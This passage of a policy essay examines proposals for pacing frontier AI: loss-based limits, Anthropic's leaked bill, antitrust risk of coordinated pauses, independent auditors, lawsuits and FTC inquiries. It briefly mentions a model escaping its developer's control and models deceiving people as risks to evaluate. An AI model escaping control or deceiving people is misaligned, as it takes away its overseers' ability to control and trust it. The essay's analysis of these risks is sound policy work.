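Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. A limit on loss alone would have treated them as equally capable. It would also encourage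 labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

The labs' figures aren't comparable either, because each lab tests its models on its own private code. If one lab's code is more repetitive than another's, an equally capable model will predict it better and reach the limit sooner. A lab could therefore make its models look weaker by choosing code that is harder to predict. An outside body could reduce this problem by giving every lab the same secret test, but it would still need a second measure for what models learn afterwards.

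OpenAI's limits would bind only labs that adopted them, each lab would measure its own progress, and a lab that exceeded the limits would risk only bad publicity. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman do give a good reason to keep competition in any such scheme. They argue that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

### Anthropic's leaked bill

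In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

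The $1 billion threshold is low compared with a $10 trillion catastrophe. The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to meet. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster at some point in the next year would have an expected cost of $100 billion, but a lab could argue that nothing was about to happen. The Next Web reported that the government would have to convince a court.

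Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to please the lab.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's policies as sensible, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to make changes. Amodei's November principles are tougher than the draft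 in at least three ways: testers would need licenses, they could block internal training, and states could mostly go further than federal law. Anthropic will show how much it is willing to give up by whether it lobbies for the principles or for something closer to the draft.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | Anthropic | Evaluators whom Anthropic invites | Reputation |
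| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier, if Congress passes them | The government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the lab | A blocked release or training run |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Labs that adopt them | The labs themselves | Reputation |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier labs, if Congress passes it | Registered evaluators, whom labs may pay | A blocked model, if the danger is imminent |

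### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If two labs agree to hold back better models for three months, their customers pay for worse ones in the meantime. Such a deal is legally suspect in the United States, whatever the reason for it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. A pact to delay models could count as one of these.

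Safety is a weak legal defense for an agreement that limits competition. An American engineering society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 and held that a group can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Private plaintiffs who win a competition case can collect three times their losses, so a lab's lawyers have good reason to be nervous about such agreements.

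Felstead examines a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for "coordinated pausing", under which labs would stop similar work whenever any lab's model failed a test for dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how they arranged it:

1. If each lab paused by its own choice, with no agreement, there would be little risk.
2. If the labs signed a contract to pause together, the risk would be considerable.
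3. If each lab signed a separate contract with the same auditor, and promised to pause when any lab failed, a court could still see a coordinated restriction. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least help the labs argue that the court should weigh the benefits.
4. If the law required the pause, obeying it would not violate competition law.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a unilateral choice, so it fits the first arrangement. OpenAI's limits could fit there too if each lab adopted them independently, but negotiating common limits would bring the labs closer to the second arrangement. Felstead thinks OpenAI's old promise to help a safer rival might even be a problem, because the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

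Felstead suggests new laws or official guidance to protect genuine safety cooperation. These could let labs share a method for detecting deception, for example, without letting them agree on prices. A legal requirement to pause would be better than an exemption from competition law, which would let labs slow down together but wouldn't stop one of them from cheating.

### Whom would pacing protect?

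In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) suspects that labs want to escape competition more than they fear their products. He argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that every lab has to keep paying for new models just to keep up. A truce would end that spending, but it would be illegal without the government's permission, which fear of superintelligence could help the labs get.

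The financial motive is plausible. If every lab halved its spending on research computing, Anthropic could save almost $5 billion in six months without falling behind, judging by what it spent in the first half of 2026. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the training delay and called for new rules. Investors may have hoped for less competition or reacted to something else that day, but they apparently didn't punish the company for the delay.

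Whether rules would protect the biggest labs depends on the rules. If complying with a license cost every lab $200 million a year, it would help Anthropic, which would pay about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a lab with $1 billion of revenue would pay 20%. A limit on capability would instead hold back the leaders while smaller labs catch up. Applying the strictest rules only near the frontier would also spare most small companies.

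Alexander answers the broader suspicion that the warnings are a corporate plot by noting that lab leaders gave them before they had companies, as Amodei did in 2013. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics outside the companies. More than half of those surveyed put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so owning a lab doesn't make someone give such warnings.

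This is convincing evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that the labs' proposals are good, because people who fear AI can still write rules that happen to suit their own company.

Karpf makes a similar objection. He believes Amodei means what he says but doesn't trust companies to regulate themselves. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can punish banks that misbehave. Evaluators whom Anthropic invites have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay them. If Anthropic paid them as well as its own staff, they would depend on the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon want jobs there. As a warning, he cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services.

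There is good evidence that this problem can be solved. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

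An AI law could copy this by charging every frontier lab a fee and having a public agency assign the evaluators. But judging whether a model would deceive people is much harder than measuring smoke, so rechecking would catch fewer mistakes. Paying evaluators more and banning them for a few years from taking jobs at labs they evaluated would help with the revolving door.

### Using the business laws that already exist

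Rather than wait for Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

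The lawsuit avoids the judgment-proof problem by asking a court to stop the labs before they cause a disaster. But since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can count staff time diverted to fighting a harmful practice as such a loss, which may help. The judge would still have to decide that building frontier AI is unfair in itself, and an order would bind only the five companies. The suit also penalizes lab leaders who spoke openly about the danger, because the plaintiffs can quote them.

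The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has started with a narrower inquiry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

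The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could discourage labs from breaking voluntary safety promises. If a lab advertises a 14-day wait and secretly skips it, that may be deception. But labs might respond by promising less.

The penalties may also be too small. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but can fine it for breaking an earlier order. Facebook paid a record $5 billion on those grounds in 2019, about 7% of that year's revenue, and its shares rose on the day the news broke. A fine that size might persuade a lab to protect its customers' data, but it would hardly affect a decision to build a model the lab expected to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

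### Changing what labs compete for

Rules can make caution cheaper without ending competition. Suppose three more months of tests would cost a lab $3 billion, including $2.5 billion in business lost to rivals. If the law requires every lab to run the tests, no rival can win that business by skipping them, and the cost falls to $500 million. The labs can still compete on price, reliability and everything else.

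A rule that lets each lab release its model once it passes an independent test rewards labs for being good at safety, unlike a fixed waiting period, which is equally long for careful and careless labs. A lab that could make its model safe in one month would reach customers two months before a lab that needed three, so its investors would have a reason to fund safety research. Amodei already tries to create a small version of this incentive when hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may name a practice only to fit in.

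The test would have to be hard to cheat, and nobody yet has one that can show a very capable model is safe. Until somebody does, a minimum waiting period is a sensible addition because it at least gives evaluators time to examine the model. The best combination is probably compulsory testing of frontier models before risky training and before release, by evaluators whom the labs neither choose nor pay directly, with liability and compulsory insurance for accidents whose damage labs can afford to pay for. Congress or a regulator should set any limits on capability, because labs that agreed on their own limits could be accused of forming a cartel and would have no way to stop a lab from breaking the agreement.

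American rules wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, and Doctorow cites an estimate of four months for models that anyone can download. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed each new generation of models by that full period, the first wait alone would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and because Chinese labs learn partly by copying American ones. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to offset the loss.
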